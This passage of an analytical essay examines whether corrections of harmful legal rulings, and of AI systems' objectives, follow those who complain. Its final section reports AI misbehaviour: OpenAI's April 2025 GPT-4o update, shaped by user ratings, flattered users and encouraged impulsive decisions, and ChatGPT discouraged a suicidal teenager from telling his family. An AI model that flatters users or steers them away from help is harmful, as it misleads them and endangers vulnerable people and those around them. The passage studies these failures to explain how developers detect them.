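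*Deal* was clearly the graver ruling for the people who lost, measured in years of prison per person. A prosecutor could reply that *Bailey* also did harm, because it weakened a penalty meant to keep guns out of the drug trade. The potential victims of gun crime are a very large and diffuse group, and a fair rating would have to count them. It would also have to estimate how many crimes the extra penalty prevented, which is far harder to establish than the length of a sentence. But potential victims had the Department of Justice to make their case, while prisoners had nobody with comparable access.

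The reversal of *Deal* also shows that severe harm can lead people to complain, though slowly. Julie Stewart founded Families Against Mandatory Minimums in 1991 after her brother went to prison for growing marijuana. Relatives could campaign for prisoners, who could not do so themselves. By 2018 they had allies on the left and the right, and the Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police organization, endorsed the bill. Crime had also fallen far since 1993, so voting for shorter sentences was less risky for legislators.

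### Habeas corpus

The stakes are also high in habeas corpus cases, and Christiansen and Eskridge rate override activity there as very high. But most of the fourteen decisions that Congress overrode in the 1996 statute had already made it hard for prisoners to get a hearing, and the statute made it even harder.

*Schlup v. Delo* (1995) was one of them. Lloyd Schlup, on death row in Missouri, had new evidence that he had taken no part in the prison killing for which a jury had convicted him. He raised his claims in a second petition, which courts would normally refuse to hear. The Supreme Court said that a court should hear them if the new evidence made it more likely than not that no reasonable juror would have convicted him. Under the 1996 statute, a prisoner who files a second petition based on new facts generally has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that no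 reasonable juror would have convicted him, and must also show that careful investigation could not have uncovered the facts earlier.

The model fits this history only if the complaint came from the prisoners' opponents. State governments and local prosecutors wanted to end repeated petitions, which cost them money and delayed executions. The Department of Justice supported reform in general but stayed largely neutral on the individual overrides. Relatives of people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, whose loss was as severe as any, lobbied for the law, and prisoners could not block it. Any test of whether severity predicts reversal must therefore record whether an override reduced the harm or added to it.

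Prisoners are unpopular and unorganized, and it is hard to know which hurts them more. Christiansen and Eskridge report that prisoners almost never win overrides that protect them, and quote the legal scholar William Stuntz's description of criminal lawmaking as "an auction, not a political compromise," in which legislators keep raising penalties. Legislators might do this even if prisoners had excellent lobbyists, because voters want harsher penalties.

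Disabled children also cannot lobby, but they have the public's sympathy. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to let parents who won special education cases recover their legal fees. Congress reversed this rule in 1986 and, unusually, applied the change to past cases. Parents and disability groups spoke for the children, so sympathy alone may not explain the reversal. The episode suggests that people who cannot lobby may still get a ruling reversed if they have popular advocates.

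### When both sides are strong

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs private employers' pension and health plans, tests a different part of the model. It was the fourth most litigated statute on the list that Christiansen and Eskridge used, and they think the Court's rulings on it are inconsistent and impractical, but they rate its override activity as very low.

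*Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993) shows the harm such a ruling can do. When Kaiser Steel wound down its steelmaking, many workers retired early. They said the pension plan ran short of money because its actuary had failed to allow for the added cost. After the plan ended, federal insurance paid them substantially less than their full pensions. The Court held 5–4 that ERISA did not let them recover their losses from the actuary, because the majority read "equitable relief" in the statute to exclude ordinary money damages. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2003 that this reading was a mistake, and that the Court had made it in a series of cases.

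The people who lose ERISA cases include insurers and members of large unions, so their complaints should reach Congress. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that Congress does not act because banks and unions are evenly matched and no legislator has taken on such a dull and complicated subject. They qualify this explanation with "presumably" and do not test it.

Their explanation is plausible, because many pension rulings decide which of two parties bears a loss. If the amount at stake doubles, the losing side has twice as much reason to seek an override and the winning side has twice as much reason to stop one. Greater harm then makes both sides lobby harder without making a correction more likely. A harm that falls on one side and benefits nobody in particular should be easier to fix.

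Congress may have other reasons for not acting. Employers do not have to offer pensions, so legislators may worry that a stricter law would lead some to stop. The Court has also softened its position without help from Congress, suggesting in *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011) that workers could sometimes recover money from the people who manage a plan. Congress has acted on ERISA in at least one other case. In 1981 the Court let stand a decision that ERISA displaced a Hawaii law on health insurance for workers, and in January 1983 Congress exempted certain local health care laws. A state government had requested the change, which threatened few interests elsewhere.

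Christiansen and Eskridge see the same stalemate in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, the main law on unions and collective bargaining. Unions and employers are far better organized than prisoners, but they have had little more success in getting Congress to reverse rulings on that law.

### What studies of lobbying add

Research on lobbying in general covers many more decisions than the override studies do. In the largest such study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues before the federal government for up to four years. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had recently worked on. About 60% of the issues ended with no change in policy, and the side with more money won only about half the time. Having senior officials as allies predicted success better than having more money did.

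These results fit the ERISA case, since a well-funded campaign often meets a well-funded defense. They are less reassuring about people who never start a campaign, because the study included only issues that someone had hired a lobbyist to work on. In the model's terms, Baumgartner and his co-authors learned a lot about *u* but very little about *r*. They also point out that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so groups that were strong in the past may now need only to defend what they have.

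An experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, gives unusually direct evidence about *h*. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that the visitors were constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Because the request was otherwise the same, the difference cannot have come from the gravity of the complaint. However, the experiment measured access to officials, which may not lead to legislation.

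In *Prioritized Interests*, Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) studied the positions organizations took on thousands of bills and found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if many different kinds of interests supported it. Larger campaign contributions from its supporters made no clear difference. This helps explain why prisoners' families did better once conservatives and police groups joined them. But a group needs some organization before it can form a coalition.

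Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people's preferences and 0.56 for interest groups' positions. For the average citizen's preferences it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

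Critics doubt that the data can separate the influence of the rich from that of everyone else. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which is close enough to half that the difference could easily be chance. This weakens the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but not the finding on interest groups, which rests on a separate comparison.

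Neither side of that dispute measured harm. Pollsters ask what people want, and a mild preference shared by millions counts for more in a survey than severe harm to a few thousand. Pollsters also seldom ask about technical rulings. The general research gives fairly good reasons to think that *h* varies with status and that *u* is often low, but the link between severity and complaint is almost untested.

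### A study that could settle it

To test that link, researchers would need severity ratings that do not depend on how anyone responded to the ruling. A panel could read each ruling soon after it came out and estimate how many people it would affect, how badly, for how long, and whether a later change in the law could repair the damage. The panel should rate the ruling before any hearing or campaign, because a ruling may look more serious once people have protested. For older rulings, the panel could rely only on documents from the time. A second panel should independently rate a sample of the rulings to show how far people agree about severity.

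Other researchers would then record mobilization separately, using testimony, lobbying disclosures and letters to committees to establish who complained and when. The dates matter because a group that organized before the ruling cannot have been responding to the harm the ruling caused.

The sample should cover all rulings, including those nobody objected to and those of the federal appeals courts. Lindquist and Yalof (2001), in *Congressional responses to federal circuit court decisions*, report that Congress seldom responds to those courts, so many of their harmful rulings probably stay in force. The analysis should also account for other influences on Congress, including the ideological distance that Uribe and colleagues measured. *Opportunity and Overrides* proposes that Congress also considers how much public support the Court has at the time. If so, two equally harmful rulings could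 have different chances of reversal because one came out when the Court was popular. Since *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses* treats whether Congress acts and when it acts as separate questions, the study should follow each ruling for decades.

The most informative comparison would be between severe and mild rulings against people who have few ways to complain. If Congress reversed the severe ones much more often, the pluralists would have strong evidence that grave harm gets noticed anyway. If Congress reversed severe and mild rulings at about the same rate for these people, but at sharply different rates for well-organized losers, the complaint view would be largely right.

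Such a study would need about 760 rulings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 1% and 3%. In Eskridge's comparison set, diffuse citizens and the poor lost about 12 Supreme Court cases a year, so collecting enough of them would take more than a century. A study of hearings, which are more common than overrides, would need fewer rulings, about 290 of each kind to detect a difference between hearing rates of 20% and 30%. That is feasible if the study includes the appeals courts, but it would show only whether severe harm gets attention.

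Even a large sample would leave some doubt about cause and effect, because groups with strong organizations differ from others in many ways. A sudden change in one group's ability to complain would help researchers isolate the effect of complaints. Congress made such a change in 1996, when it barred legal aid offices that receive federal grants from most lobbying and from bringing class actions. Poor people lost some of their best advocates for reasons unrelated to how harmful particular rulings were. If complaints matter as much as proponents of that explanation think, committees should afterward have examined fewer of the rulings that hurt the poor, compared with equally severe rulings against other groups. The same Congress may also have become less sympathetic to poor people, so researchers would need to check whether attention fell most in the places and fields where legal aid lawyers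 had been most active.

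## Whether courts should rule for those who cannot lobby

Such a study would take years, and judges have to decide unclear cases in the meantime. If only some losing parties can get Congress to correct a mistake, a court could consider this when it decides who loses.

The legal scholar Elhauge (2002) argued in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* that when a court can't tell what legislators want, it should sometimes choose the reading more likely to provoke a response from them, even if another reading is slightly more likely to match their wishes. This often means ruling against the side better able to get an override, because that side can ask Congress to fix the ruling if it is wrong.

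The idea comes from contract law, where courts use default rules to fill gaps the parties left. Some of these rules push people to reveal what they know. A carrier that delivers a machine part late normally owes only the losses it could have foreseen, so a factory that would lose $50,000 a day has a reason to warn the carrier. Elhauge's proposal gives Congress a similar reason to make its wishes clear, either in the original statute or in an override.

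Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, treats this approach as close to a last resort. A judge should first look for recent official acts, such as an agency's interpretation, that show what the current legislature would enact. If there are none, the judge should estimate what the enacting legislature wanted, using sources such as committee reports. A ruling meant to provoke a legislative response makes sense only if both inquiries leave real doubt, one side is much more likely than the other to get a mistake corrected, and the consequences of waiting for Congress are acceptable.

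### A worked example

Suppose a statute has two readings, one favoring an organized industry and the other favoring a diffuse group, and each is equally likely to be right. If the court wrongly rules against the industry, the chance of an override is 40%. If it wrongly rules against the diffuse group, the chance is 2%. Assume for now that Congress never reverses a correct ruling. The chance that the court makes an error and Congress leaves it in place is then

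ruling against the industry: 0.5 × 0.60 = 30%

ruling against the diffuse group: 0.5 × 0.98 = 49%

The court is equally likely to be wrong either way, but fewer errors last if it rules against the industry. Inaction by Congress is then also stronger evidence that the ruling was right. It raises that probability from 50% to 62.5%, compared with about 50.5% after a ruling against the diffuse group.

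Let *p* be the chance that the industry's reading is right. The chance of an uncorrected error is 0.60*p* if the court rules against the industry and 0.98(1 − *p*) if it rules against the diffuse group. These are equal when *p* is about 62%.

| Chance that the industry is right | Surviving error if the industry loses | Surviving error if the diffuse group loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 49% |
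| 60% | 36% | 39% |
| 62% | 37% | 37% |
| 70% | 42% | 29% |

When one reading is more than 62% likely to be right, the court does better to follow it. The threshold depends mainly on how often the organized side can get a mistake corrected. If that side could get 90% of mistakes corrected, the court should rule against it unless its reading was at least 91% likely to be right. If it could get only 4% corrected, the threshold would fall to 50.5%, and the rule would matter little except when the two readings were almost equally likely.

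Eskridge's 1991 figures can be used to estimate roughly how often Congress corrects a wrong ruling, if we assume that half the rulings against each group were wrong and that Congress overrode only wrong ones. The chance of correction is then twice the recorded override rate, or about 42% for the federal government, 4% for business and 3% for diffuse citizens. On these assumptions, the rule makes a considerable difference when people who can't lobby face the government, but almost none when they face business. Even if business's true override rate were 10%, near the top of the plausible range, the threshold would be only about 55%.

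Elhauge is more optimistic about how often Congress responds. *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (Garrett, 2009) explains his reasoning. Congress overrides only 6% to 8% of the Supreme Court's statutory rulings, but Elhauge assumes the Court tries to provoke a response in only about a tenth of cases. If most overrides come from that tenth, the rate there could be between 60% and 90%. Garrett points out that nobody has evidence for this figure, and that courts use many of the canons on Elhauge's list too often for his assumption of a tenth to be likely.

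### When Congress reverses correct rulings

The example assumed that organized losers win overrides only when the ruling was wrong. Suppose the industry can also get 10% of correct rulings reversed, while the diffuse group can never do so. If the court rules against the industry, the law then ends up wrong 35% of the time, with 30 percentage points from uncorrected errors and 5 from reversals of correct rulings. This is still better than the 49% that results from ruling for the industry, but the advantage disappears if the industry can reverse 38% of correct rulings. At 40%, the industry wins overrides equally often whether it is right or wrong, so whether the legislature overrides a ruling gives no information about whether the ruling was correct.

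Whether this is a serious problem depends on what makes a ruling right. Elhauge wants courts to satisfy "enactable preferences," meaning whatever the legislative process would pass if it took up the issue, given its committees, vetoes and elections. By that standard, an override shows the right answer almost by definition. But if the right ruling is the reading that does less harm, a powerful group could easily get the legislature to replace a good ruling with a bad statute.

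*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) shows how much these standards can differ. The Supreme Court held that the military commissions President George W. Bush had created to try detainees at Guantánamo Bay violated federal law. Congress authorized new commissions less than four months later. Elhauge counts the ruling as a success because the detainees had so little political influence that an override was predictable, and the override made clear what Congress wanted. For the detainees, winning mostly meant that Congress had to vote openly on their trials, which may be worth something but is much less than protection from harm.

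### Lenity for criminal defendants

Elhauge's best example is the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Judges have traditionally justified the rule by saying that people deserve fair warning of what is illegal and that legislatures, not courts, should define crimes. Elhauge adds that prosecutors who lose can go to Congress, whereas defendants almost never get help there. Garrett, who doubts much of Elhauge's theory, agrees that lenity generally fits it, except perhaps for some white-collar defendants.

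The two gun cases discussed earlier fit this argument. Congress reversed *Bailey*, which prosecutors had lost, much faster than it changed the rule in *Deal*, which a defendant had lost. If the Court had ruled for Deal and misjudged what Congress wanted, the Department of Justice could probably have persuaded Congress to fix the error within a few years.

Courts have not settled how much doubt should trigger lenity. SCOTUSblog reports that every federal appeals court has at different times used both a "reasonable doubt" standard and a stricter one that requires "grievous ambiguity." In the worked example, if prosecutors could correct 90% of mistakes, a court trying to minimize lasting errors would favor the defendant even when the government's reading was considerably more likely to be correct, which is close to the reasonable doubt standard. If they could correct only 40%, the court would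 favor the defendant only in fairly close cases.

The Supreme Court may be moving toward a stronger version of lenity. In *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), it ruled 5–4 that the First Step Act's shorter sentences for gun crimes can apply to prisoners who are resentenced after a court threw out their old sentences. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* describes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's majority opinion as a turn toward Justice Neil Gorsuch's view that courts should take lenity more seriously.

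Some legislatures have rejected lenity. In 1864 Oregon told its courts to read the provisions of its criminal code according to "the fair import of their terms" instead of strictly. By the early 1900s ten states or territories had nearly identical laws, according to *State Anti-Lenity Statutes and Judicial Resistance*. These laws are evidence against the idea that lawmakers generally want courts to put the risk of error on prosecutors.

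### Proposals that favor the weak more openly

Eskridge argued in a 1991 study that courts pay too little attention to interests that are unrepresented in politics. If judges try to anticipate what Congress will accept, they will tend to favor groups that could persuade Congress to override a ruling. Such judges have no reason to worry about how a group that Congress ignores will respond to a loss, and legislators have little reason to hear its complaint.

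In 2014, Christiansen and Eskridge proposed that courts resolve close cases "in favor of interests not well represented in the legislative process." They call this rule a "meta-canon" because it would guide judges when the usual canons leave the answer in doubt. Their evidence is that very few overrides help the poor or prisoners, while many address the interests of business, women, racial minorities, state governments, prosecutors and disabled people. On that evidence, the rule would protect fewer groups than its wording might suggest.

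Christiansen and Eskridge's rule goes further than Elhauge's. Suppose poor tenants face a large landlord over an unclear housing statute, and neither side has a realistic chance of an override. Elhauge's argument gives the court no reason to favor the tenants, because Congress would not respond to a ruling against the landlord. Under Christiansen and Eskridge's rule, the court would favor them anyway. The justification must be that people with the least say in the law should not bear errors that nobody will correct.

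Their certification proposal would protect some override bills from a filibuster, making errors easier to correct after the ruling. If certification raised the diffuse group's chance of an override from 2% to 20%, the share of cases in which an error against it survived would fall from 49% to 40%. The court could then follow the more probable reading in more cases, because its errors would be less likely to last.

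But a faster vote helps anyone whose bill reaches the floor. In 2017 businesses won the repeal of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's arbitration rule by a single vote in the Senate, under a different procedure that also bars filibusters.

### Whether judges can tell who is powerful

Elhauge's rule requires judges to predict which side could get an override, and Garrett doubts they can. Judges would have to compare the influence of interest groups and look for a lasting imbalance. Each side's lawyers would probably hire political scientists to testify.

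Political influence also changes. Elhauge counts a canon that favors Indian tribes among the rules protecting the powerless, but as Garrett notes, some tribes now have money and skilled lobbyists, though many of their members may still have little influence. A canon that treats every tribe as powerless will sometimes protect leaders who could have lobbied Congress themselves.

Elhauge replies that judges would not need a new political study in each case. They could use established canons such as lenity, which already reflect broad differences in power. A court's decision also affects the odds of correction whether or not judges consider them, so ignoring those odds makes sense only if judges' estimates of them are worse than random. In the worked example, when cases are evenly balanced, a judge who correctly identifies the stronger side 70% of the time would leave an error in place in about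 36% of cases, compared with 39.5% for a coin toss.

The reply is weaker when judges choose the less likely reading of a statute because of their view of who holds power. The kind of power they look for also matters, because a group that can block a bill, as business often can, may still be unable to get a ruling overridden.

Garrett illustrates the difficulty with *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority to regulate cigarettes as they are usually marketed. Elhauge thinks the Court was right to follow its best estimate of what the enacting Congress wanted, because the evidence about current wishes conflicted. Garrett argues that the case met Elhauge's own conditions for provoking a response from Congress. The statute was more than sixty years old, and tobacco companies had long been able to stop bills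 they disliked. The FDA's rules covered only matters such as advertising, labels and sales to children, so leaving them in force would not have ruined the industry. If the companies had lost, they would have had to persuade Congress to act.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the ruling. This suggests that the Court put the burden of going to Congress on the side that would find it harder to get a quick response. However, nobody knows whether the companies could have won an override if the Court had ruled for the FDA. If they could not, that ruling might still have been better for public health, but Elhauge's theory would not have justified it.

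### When Congress does not answer

The rule of deciding against the organized side depends on a legislature that still passes overrides, and Congress has passed far fewer since 1998. If the organized side's chance of correcting an error fell from 40% to 4%, uncorrected errors would remain in 48% of cases when that side loses and 49% when the diffuse group does, so the rule would mostly change who bears the errors.

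Elhauge's partial answer is that legislators who know how courts will treat unclear wording may write clearer statutes, a benefit that a count of overrides would miss. Garrett responds that legislators often can't be clearer because they draft in a hurry, fail to foresee cases, or can't agree on precise words and so choose vague ones.

The problem has become more pressing since Elhauge wrote, because the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron*, the doctrine of deference to agencies, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The first step in Elhauge's system relied heavily on *Chevron*, so more cases may now reach the later steps. *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule*, published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that supports limited government, argues that the decision pushes Congress to write more specific laws. If Congress does not respond, those who needed the agency's rule may go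 without it.

Even when Congress overrides a mistaken ruling, the losing side suffers until it does. Suppose an override takes four years, an uncorrected error lasts twenty, and the two readings are equally likely. Ruling against the organized side then causes an average of 6.8 years of error, compared with 9.8 for ruling against the diffuse group. Accounting for delay lowers the threshold from 62% to about 59%.

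These figures treat a year of error as equally bad for both sides. If a wrong ruling does about one and a half times as much harm per year to the organized side as to the other, ruling against the organized side no longer reduces total harm. A later override cannot help a company that has had to close or a defendant who has already served a wrongful sentence. Garrett doubts that courts can judge these harms well, since trial evidence concerns the people in the case and not everyone the ruling will affect.

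### Whether judges have the authority

Some objections would remain even if judges could predict overrides perfectly. In the worked example, the diffuse group ends up with the law on its side 80% of the time if the court rules against the industry, but only 1% of the time if the court rules for the industry. Elhauge's aim may be to find out what Congress wants, but the choice of default has a very large effect on who wins. A litigant could reasonably object to losing because somebody else might find it harder to lobby for an override.

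Elhauge's *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* had raised a related objection in 1991. By then several scholars, including Eskridge, had argued that courts should defer less to legislatures because interest groups have too much influence over them. Elhauge answered that interest group theory could not support this conclusion.

Courts that rule for those who cannot lobby have to decide how much influence is too much. Suppose Congress protects 10,000 steelworkers' jobs with a tariff that costs each of 100 million consumers $5 a year. The steelworkers may have won because they were better organized, or because legislators thought losing a job was much worse than losing $5. To call their influence excessive, a judge must first decide how much their interests should count, and judges have no special authority to decide that.

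Organized groups can also influence the courts, for example by lobbying over judicial appointments, and they would have more reason to do so if judges had more power. Stricter review could increase their advantage over the general public, because if courts make every new law harder to obtain, a trade association can pay for a longer campaign more easily than consumers can.

Elhauge's later proposal is mostly compatible with this argument, even though it would often have courts rule against powerful groups. Judges would predict who could get an override, not decide how much influence anyone deserves. In the 2002 article, Elhauge explicitly rejects reading every unclear statute against interest groups. A powerful group would lose only when its loss is likely to produce a clear answer from Congress, which would remain free to give the group everything it wants. Elhauge adds that if the political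 process were too distorted to deserve respect, judges would have no reason to obey clear statutes either.

That last argument is less convincing, because a judge can accept that Congress has the authority to pass a bad law and still doubt that it would have resolved an unclear provision fairly. But the 1991 article creates a problem for Christiansen and Eskridge's rule, because deciding that an interest is "not well represented" requires some idea of what good representation is. They can reply that prisoners are an easy case on almost any standard, and that judges must choose somebody to bear the risk when the law is unclear.

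Kysar (2011), in *Penalty Default Interpretive Canons*, offers a more modest approach that targets hidden favors. Congress's rules require members to disclose some provisions that benefit special interests, but Congress often has no way to enforce them. Kysar suggests that courts interpret statutes as if members had followed those rules, and refuse to give effect to undisclosed benefits. Legislators would then have a reason to reveal such deals before the vote, when opponents could still object. Congress could still favor any group it likes, and judges would not have to rank groups by power. But this approach would not help people like Deal, who lost because of how the Court read a public provision and had nobody to lobby Congress to change it.

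## The case that corrections to AI objectives follow those who complain

Thomas Deal had nobody to take his case to Congress. People harmed by an AI system can be in a similar position, because the company that built it may never hear from them. Developers find some errors through their own testing but rely on people outside the company to notice and report others. If some people can notice and report errors much more easily than others can, developers may correct the errors that draw complaints and leave equally harmful ones alone.

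### How a developer learns that an objective is wrong

The easiest way to report a bad answer is to rate it. OpenAI's ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. OpenAI uses these ratings to compare versions of a model and has also used them in training. People can also complain to the company or on social media, talk to a journalist, sue, or file an incident report. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm from anyone, though it relies heavily on news stories.

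| Route | Paying users | Free users | Affected people who are not users | People who don't know they were harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Yes | Yes | No | They may rate the harmful answer highly |
| Complaints to the company | Yes, and they can threaten to cancel | Yes, but they have no subscription to cancel | Yes, with little leverage | No |
| Press | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a journalist is interested | Only if someone else finds the harm |
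| Lawsuits | Yes, if they can show an injury | Yes, if they can show an injury | Sometimes, as when a user's relatives sue | Not until they find out |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they know where to report | Only if someone else reports it |

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot which applicants for a flat look unreliable, and the chatbot marks down a reliable applicant because of her surname. The landlord may rate the answer highly, but the applicant never sees the conversation, so she can't rate it, and she may not know that the landlord used AI.

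The routes also differ in how much weight they give to severe harm. A thumbs-down counts the same whether an answer wasted a minute or cost someone their savings, so ratings mostly measure how many users dislike something. A lawsuit can succeed on behalf of one badly injured person, but it usually comes long after the injury.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the error, the updated model also fueled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

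Users' ratings probably helped cause the problem. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

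OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people liked the update. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the test had liked it.

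After the update, ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

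Users in the test liked a model that other users hated, probably in part because a single compliment is pleasant and the person receiving it can't tell that everyone else is getting the same one. People who shared their conversations online could see the pattern. If this explanation is right, mobilization corrected an error that private ratings had helped to create.

The quick withdrawal fits the complaint view, but OpenAI was also watching its own data over the weekend, and some of its staff already had doubts. The flattery the company left in place is stronger evidence. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default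 model until August.

During the spring and summer, some users had far worse experiences than unwanted praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. The April update was available for only a few days, so it probably does not explain most of these cases.

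Many people in this kind of trouble did not complain, because they thought the conversations were wonderful. In March, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and other abuses, but not for signs of psychological distress.

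OpenAI eventually responded to these harms. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on August 7, was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Raine's parents sued later that month, so their lawsuit cannot have prompted the change. Before the change, OpenAI had seen press reports, more emails and the results of a study it had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It therefore responded to severe harm without an organized campaign by the people who suffered it, but took more than three months longer than it had to respond to complaints about flattery. Part of the delay may have been technical, since restoring an old model is much easier than training a better one.

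### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The release of GPT-5 led to a second wave of complaints. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, without a transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Some users had relied on GPT-4o for creative writing and emotional conversations and found GPT-5 a poor substitute. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some had used GPT-4o as a therapist or a friend.

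On August 8, one day after the removal, Altman told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers were already canceling. By August 12, GPT-4o was back for all paying users, whose plans start at $20 a month according to VentureBeat.

Free users had protested too, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*, but they didn't get the model back. This is some of the clearest evidence that it matters who complains. But it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored free users' complaints, because the company may have been unwilling to cover the cost of running an extra model for people who paid no subscription.

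It is also debatable whether bringing back GPT-4o corrected an error. Suddenly losing a tool they used for work or emotional support harmed some users. But days before the removal, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." The model may have been hurting some of the people who most wanted it back.

OpenAI (2026) attributes GPT-4o's return to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users," who liked its warmth and wanted more time to adjust, and says the feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious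 mental health issues" and that users would be able to choose a friendlier personality.

GPT-4o's supporters won only temporarily. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August, and users got fifteen days. Some were upset enough to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

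ChatGPT has so many users that even a tenth of a percent of them is a very large number of people. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people.

Both episodes became well known because people complained loudly, so they probably make complaints look more important than they usually are. A developer may fix many other errors without telling anyone.

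### Harms that users like

If users enjoy an answer that harms them or somebody else, complaints and ratings are unlikely to reveal the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two experiments on flattering AI, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

They first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post.

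The experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either flattering or critical. The table shows how the flattering replies changed average ratings, compared with the critical ones.

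| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In both the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the same source for advice. A developer that relied on such ratings would have a reason to make its model more flattering.

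Some of the harm falls on people who are not in the conversation and so cannot rate the advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. They measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. The effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may flatter users less.

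Other work suggests the problem extends beyond flattery. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality, yet they sometimes chose answers that contained more errors. *RLHS* (2025) deals with harms that appear only later, such as those from advice that sounds good until someone follows it. It proposes simulating what would happen next and showing the rater the result. This could help with bad shopping advice, for example, but it depends on how well the simulation predicts the consequences.

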